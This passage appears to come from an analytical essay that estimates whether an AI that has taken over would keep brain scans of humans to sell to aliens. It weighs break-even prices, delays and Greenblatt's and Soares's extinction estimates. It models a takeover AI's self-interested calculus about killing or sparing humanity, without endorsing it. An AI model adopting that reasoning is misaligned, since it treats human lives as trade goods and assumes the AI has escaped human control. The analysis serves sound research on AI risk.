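The storage row assumes one 2,000-tonne archive of everybody's compressed brain images. To break even, the AI would have to be paid about the mass of the *Titanic* in the favourable case, or that of a rocky asteroid some 700 metres across in the unfavourable case. If it instead kept a 10,000-tonne archive beside every star it owned, the unfavourable break-even price would rise to about 1% of the Sun's mass. The lowest of the earlier price estimates, a tenth of a star for territories of this size, would still more than cover that.

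A month's delay is a much closer decision. A buyer as large as the AI would pay 100,000 stars on the middle price estimate, 5 billion on the highest, and 200 million on average. In the favourable case, an AI that goes by the average should accept the delay, because 200 million is eight times what it needs. In the unfavourable case, it should refuse, because it needs 40 times the highest estimate.

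### Which input matters most

Together, the three probabilities change the break-even price by a factor of 8,000 between the two cases. The price aliens would offer and the cost of the records are even more uncertain.

| Input | Range | Largest value divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sale completes | 0.1 to 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of contact | 0.05 to 0.8 | 16 |
| Chance of a willing buyer | 0.001 to 0.1 | 100 |
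| Length of the delay | 6 hours to a year | 1,500 |
| Price a buyer would pay | A tenth of a star to 5 billion stars | 50 billion |
| Cost of the records | A 2,000-tonne archive to a million stars | about 10^30 |

The result depends most on whether making the records delays the AI's ships. If it doesn't, the AI should keep the records under almost any assumptions about aliens. If it does, the price aliens would pay matters most, followed by the length of the delay. Moving the chance of meeting aliens from one end of its range to the other matters less than shortening the delay from a month to a day, although researchers have studied that chance far more than any other input.

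A month's delay could also lose the AI much less than the galaxies that recede out of reach in that time, because it may have other reasons to wait. Ord points out that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes a civilization's ships even 1 part in 5 billion faster. An AI that chose its launch date carefully would keep improving its ships until another month's research gained it only as much territory as it lost by waiting, so launching slightly after that date would make little difference to its total territory.

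For example, suppose the gains from further research halve every year. Launching a month after the best date then loses the AI only about 3% of what it would lose if research gained it nothing during that month. If the gains halve every month, it loses 28%. A superintelligence might run out of useful improvements very quickly, so 28% is probably closer. If scanning people interrupts the research, the AI bears the full loss.

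### Losses in an empty universe

The break-even prices for a month's delay are based on the mistaken assumption that the AI holds 100,000 galaxies whether or not it has neighbours. An AI with no neighbours could hold up to 20 billion galaxies, and it would lose about 25 billion stars in a month's delay, not a million.

Including those losses raises the break-even price for an AI that counts stars. In the favourable case, there is a 20% chance that it has no neighbours, so a month's delay loses it about 5 billion stars on average. Dividing by the 4% chance of payment gives a break-even price of 125 billion stars, 5,000 times the original figure. In the unfavourable case, the break-even price is about 47,500 galaxies, nearly half the territory of a neighbour of the same size.

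At the average price of 200 million stars, the favourable case justifies a delay of only about 70 minutes, compared with eight months in the simpler calculation.

This correction depends on why the AI might never meet anyone. If its ships can't survive the journey between galaxies, it loses almost nothing by starting late, because it was never going to get the distant galaxies. If that accounts for the whole 20% chance of no contact in the favourable case, the break-even price is about 20 million stars. So two AIs that agree on an 80% chance of contact can need payments that differ by a factor of 6,000, because one attributes the other 20% to being alone and the other to its ships failing.

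The original figures are also roughly right, or somewhat too high, for an AI that measures gains as a share of its territory instead of as a number of stars.

### Averaging the wrong thing

Suppose the AI thinks the two cases are equally likely. It should then average the chances of payment, which gives about 2% and a break-even price of 50 times the cost. Averaging the multiples in the table, 25 and 200,000, would wrongly put the break-even price at about 100,000 times the cost. The unfavourable case has little effect on the result because including it can at most halve the chance of payment.

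Another common shortcut is to choose a middle value for each input and multiply. The geometric midpoints of the two cases are a 20% chance of contact, a 1% chance of a buyer, and a 22% chance that a sale completes, which multiply to about 1 in 2,200. But if each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between its two values on a logarithmic scale, the average chance of payment is about 1 in 690. The shortcut gives too low an answer because it leaves out the cases in which all three chances are high, and those cases provide most of the expected payment.

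This is the opposite of the mistake that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found in estimates of alien life, which relied on a high average and overlooked a large chance of an empty universe. An AI deciding what to buy should use the average, as long as it averages the right quantity and counts losses as well as payments.

### Inputs that move together

The average of 1 in 690 holds only if the inputs are independent, meaning that learning one tells us nothing about the others. If they tend to be high together or low together, the average chance of payment rises. In the extreme case, where each input is always at the same point in its range as the others, the average is about 1 in 220. Treating related inputs as independent can therefore make a sale look about a third as likely as it is.

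One good reason to expect such a link is that civilizations used to dealing with strangers may be both more likely to want human records and better at completing a purchase. Other links would lower the AI's expected gain. For example, a civilization that has met many neighbours may have found other victims to help.

The density of expanding civilizations affects almost every quantity in the estimate. Suppose they are eight times as common as the AI expected. The typical distance between them is then half as large, so they meet in half the time, and each ends up with an eighth as many galaxies. A neighbour that trades the same share of its territory for human records gives the AI an eighth as many stars. A month's delay loses the AI twice as large a share of its territory, but because that territory is an eighth the size, the loss is a quarter as many stars. The gain from selling to one neighbour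 is therefore half as large, relative to the loss from delay, as the AI expected.

More civilizations also means more customers, but most of them would not share a border with the AI. Territories that fill space have about a dozen neighbours each, whatever their size. If the AI could sell directly to every civilization within the original distance, it would have eight times as many customers and the delay would be four times as attractive as before. In practice it would have to reach the more distant customers through its neighbours, who would keep some of the money.

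The worst error of this kind is to take the chance of contact from a crowded universe and the size of the territory from an empty one. In the model, no AI can have both 20 billion galaxies and an 80% chance of contact. Estimating the price as a share of 20 billion galaxies instead of 100,000 would overstate it by a factor of 200,000. Even within the model, small uncertainties combine into large ones. Hanson and colleagues believe they can estimate each of their three parameters to within a factor of about four, yet the largest territory they predict is 300 times the smallest.

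*Message to Any Future AI* offers about 40 arguments that an AI would benefit from preserving humanity and describes them as independent. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance of persuading the AI, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 33%. But most of them resemble Pascal's wager, so an AI that dismissed one for relying on remote possibilities would probably dismiss the rest. The whole list may therefore be only slightly more likely to persuade an AI than its strongest argument alone.

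### Payments that aren't sales

Greenblatt's notes use "trade" to cover sales to aliens the AI eventually meets, acausal trade with civilizations it never meets, and rewards from the operators of a simulation that the AI might be in.

The rule for keeping records should count only the sale. An acausal payment doesn't require contact, so it could be available even if the AI is alone in the reachable universe. Multiplying it by the chance of contact would understate it, and adding it to the price that neighbours might pay would overstate the value of a sale.

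Keeping human records might not help an AI avoid punishment. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that an AI might keep its creators alive in case it meets an alien AI that is loyal to its own creators and retaliates on behalf of others. An AI that stored scans of everyone it had killed might get no credit for the scans, which could even serve as evidence against it. The essay also says that sparing people might take so few resources that it proves very little about the AI's character.

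This motive can easily outweigh the hope of a sale. In an online discussion of whether an AI would spare humanity, one participant guessed that a young AI should see at least a 10% chance that it is in a simulation and about a 10% chance that it will meet aliens. The participant gave preserving humans a 1 in 10 chance of making a difference in each case, which would reduce the risk to the AI's survival by a total of 2 percentage points. Only half of that reduction involves aliens, and none of it comes from selling them anything.

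An AI that valued every star equally would give up to 1,000 of its 100,000 galaxies to remove a 1% chance of losing them all. By comparison, a 4% chance of an average payment is worth about 8 million stars. If the participant is even roughly right about the danger from aliens, an AI would keep people alive for its own safety, and the possible sale would hardly affect its decision. Another participant objected that an AI could reduce the risk almost as much by storing people's genomes and brain maps. That depends on whether the aliens would object to the killing itself or only to the permanent loss.

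### Greenblatt's estimates

The most detailed published probabilities are Greenblatt's, in Redwood Research's notes, but they concern keeping people alive rather than keeping records of them. He thinks an AI that has taken over is about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or caught in a race. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

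He also sees perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of those obstacles. Allowing for this, he originally estimated about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want people dead, he expected about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

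When a commenter asked how much of the small motive came from trade, Greenblatt said he wasn't sure but suggested 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own concern for people. Taken literally, that split attributes 51 of the 85 percentage points to trade. He didn't say how much of the trade share came from sales to aliens.

He later estimated a 35% chance that an AI would care enough on its own account to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources, and a 75% chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one applies is 84%, close to his original 85%.

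That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the 75% assumes that the AI cares about acausal trade and that nobody else is offering more for a different outcome. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold, the contribution from trade falls to about 38%. The chance that at least one motive applies then falls to 59%, or to 38% if the AI's own concern never occurs without the incentive from trade.

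Greenblatt accepts that if humans turned out, after careful thought, not to care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less kindness from AIs and fewer offers from anyone else. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of all people to about 35%, and his estimate of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%.

His threshold of a ten-billionth happens to equal the loss from a month's delay in the two cases. For a sale to contribute that much with the favourable probabilities, the buyer would have to pay 1 part in 400 million of the AI's holdings, which is 250 times the middle price estimate but well below the average. With the unfavourable probabilities, the buyer would have to pay 1 part in 50,000, which no estimate supports.

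For sales alone to support his argument, Greenblatt would need inputs close to the favourable case, a reasonable chance of very generous buyers, and an AI that measures its gains as a share of its territory rather than as a number of stars. He does expect many AIs to think in shares. If acausal trade works, his figures could hold without the assumptions about aliens, even if the AI were certain that it would never meet another civilization. He considers it plausible that an AI could arrange acausal trades before its industry killed everyone.

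### Soares's reply

Soares answered Greenblatt on Twitter. He took Greenblatt to think that the chance of the AI selling copies of people to aliens was above 50%. He doubted this, and called the outcome "somewhat specific and narrow". He was willing to acknowledge the possibility, but thought it too exotic to mention every time someone explains the basic danger.

Greenblatt and Soares are partly estimating different things. Greenblatt's 85% is the chance that the AI has a motive, while Soares was talking about the chance that something particular happens to people. These chances can differ widely. In the favourable case, an AI that gives up only storage space will certainly keep the records, but there is a 96% chance that nobody ever buys them. Soares can therefore accept every favourable input and still be right that a sale is unlikely.

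He would need to be much more pessimistic to conclude that the AI wouldn't bother with records. Even the unfavourable probabilities justify using an asteroid's resources to store the records. He would have to think that aliens would pay practically nothing, that some other drawback outweighs the payment, or that the AI would have to delay its ships. He doesn't seem to hold any of these views strongly, since he has said that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states.

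His other objection doesn't depend on the inputs. He expects that most ways of carrying out such a sale would include a step that most people would call death. It is hard to say whether someone has survived if aliens buy several copies of them, wake them in a zoo after billions of years, or alter their mind before restoring it. Soares considers these puzzles a distraction from the main point, that people would have lost control of their future.

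Greenblatt concedes much of this by counting a scan without consent as death unless the person would accept it after reflection. But he thinks keeping people physically alive is only slightly more expensive than scanning them, so an AI with a reason to preserve them would often respect their wishes. He would also be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that those humans consider about as bad as being killed.

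A commenter on the notes thought this was too optimistic about aliens, who could want a vast range of things and might care about our choices roughly as much as we care about those of trees. The commenter said they would have put the chance that trade saves people from something like death below 1% if they didn't doubt their own reasoning.

That figure is consistent with the favourable case. If the AI has a 4% chance of completing a sale, and a quarter of buyers would restore people to lives they would accept, each recorded person has a 1% chance of a good outcome. With the unfavourable probabilities, the chance is about 1 in 800,000.

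### How other writers have approached it

Few others have put numbers on the whole argument. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* estimates that the atoms in human bodies are worth less than "10E-11" to an AI. Strictly, that is a ten-billionth, though Turchin may have meant a hundred-billionth. Either figure would be generous for the atoms, but a delay of a few days to a month could lose the AI just as much. An AI could therefore agree that our atoms are nearly worthless and still refuse the delay needed to gather us.

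*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* gives no probabilities and doesn't claim that an AI is likely to spare anyone. It leaves open how an AI should reason about its own existence and what happens when many AIs compete in a busy cosmos. In the two cases here, the chance of contact changes the break-even price by a factor of 16 if the AI's losses are the same with or without neighbours. Crowding could change the price much more, because it also determines how much territory the AI could lose.

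A reader of Greenblatt's notes complained that they never know how seriously to take percentages like these, and suspected that nobody knows enough to give any. Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort, and says that whether people expect 25% or 90% of humanity to die in a takeover shouldn't much affect what they do now. His figures are more useful for locating disagreements than for predicting what an AI would do. The largest of these disagreements is about acausal trade, and evidence about reachable aliens can't settle it.
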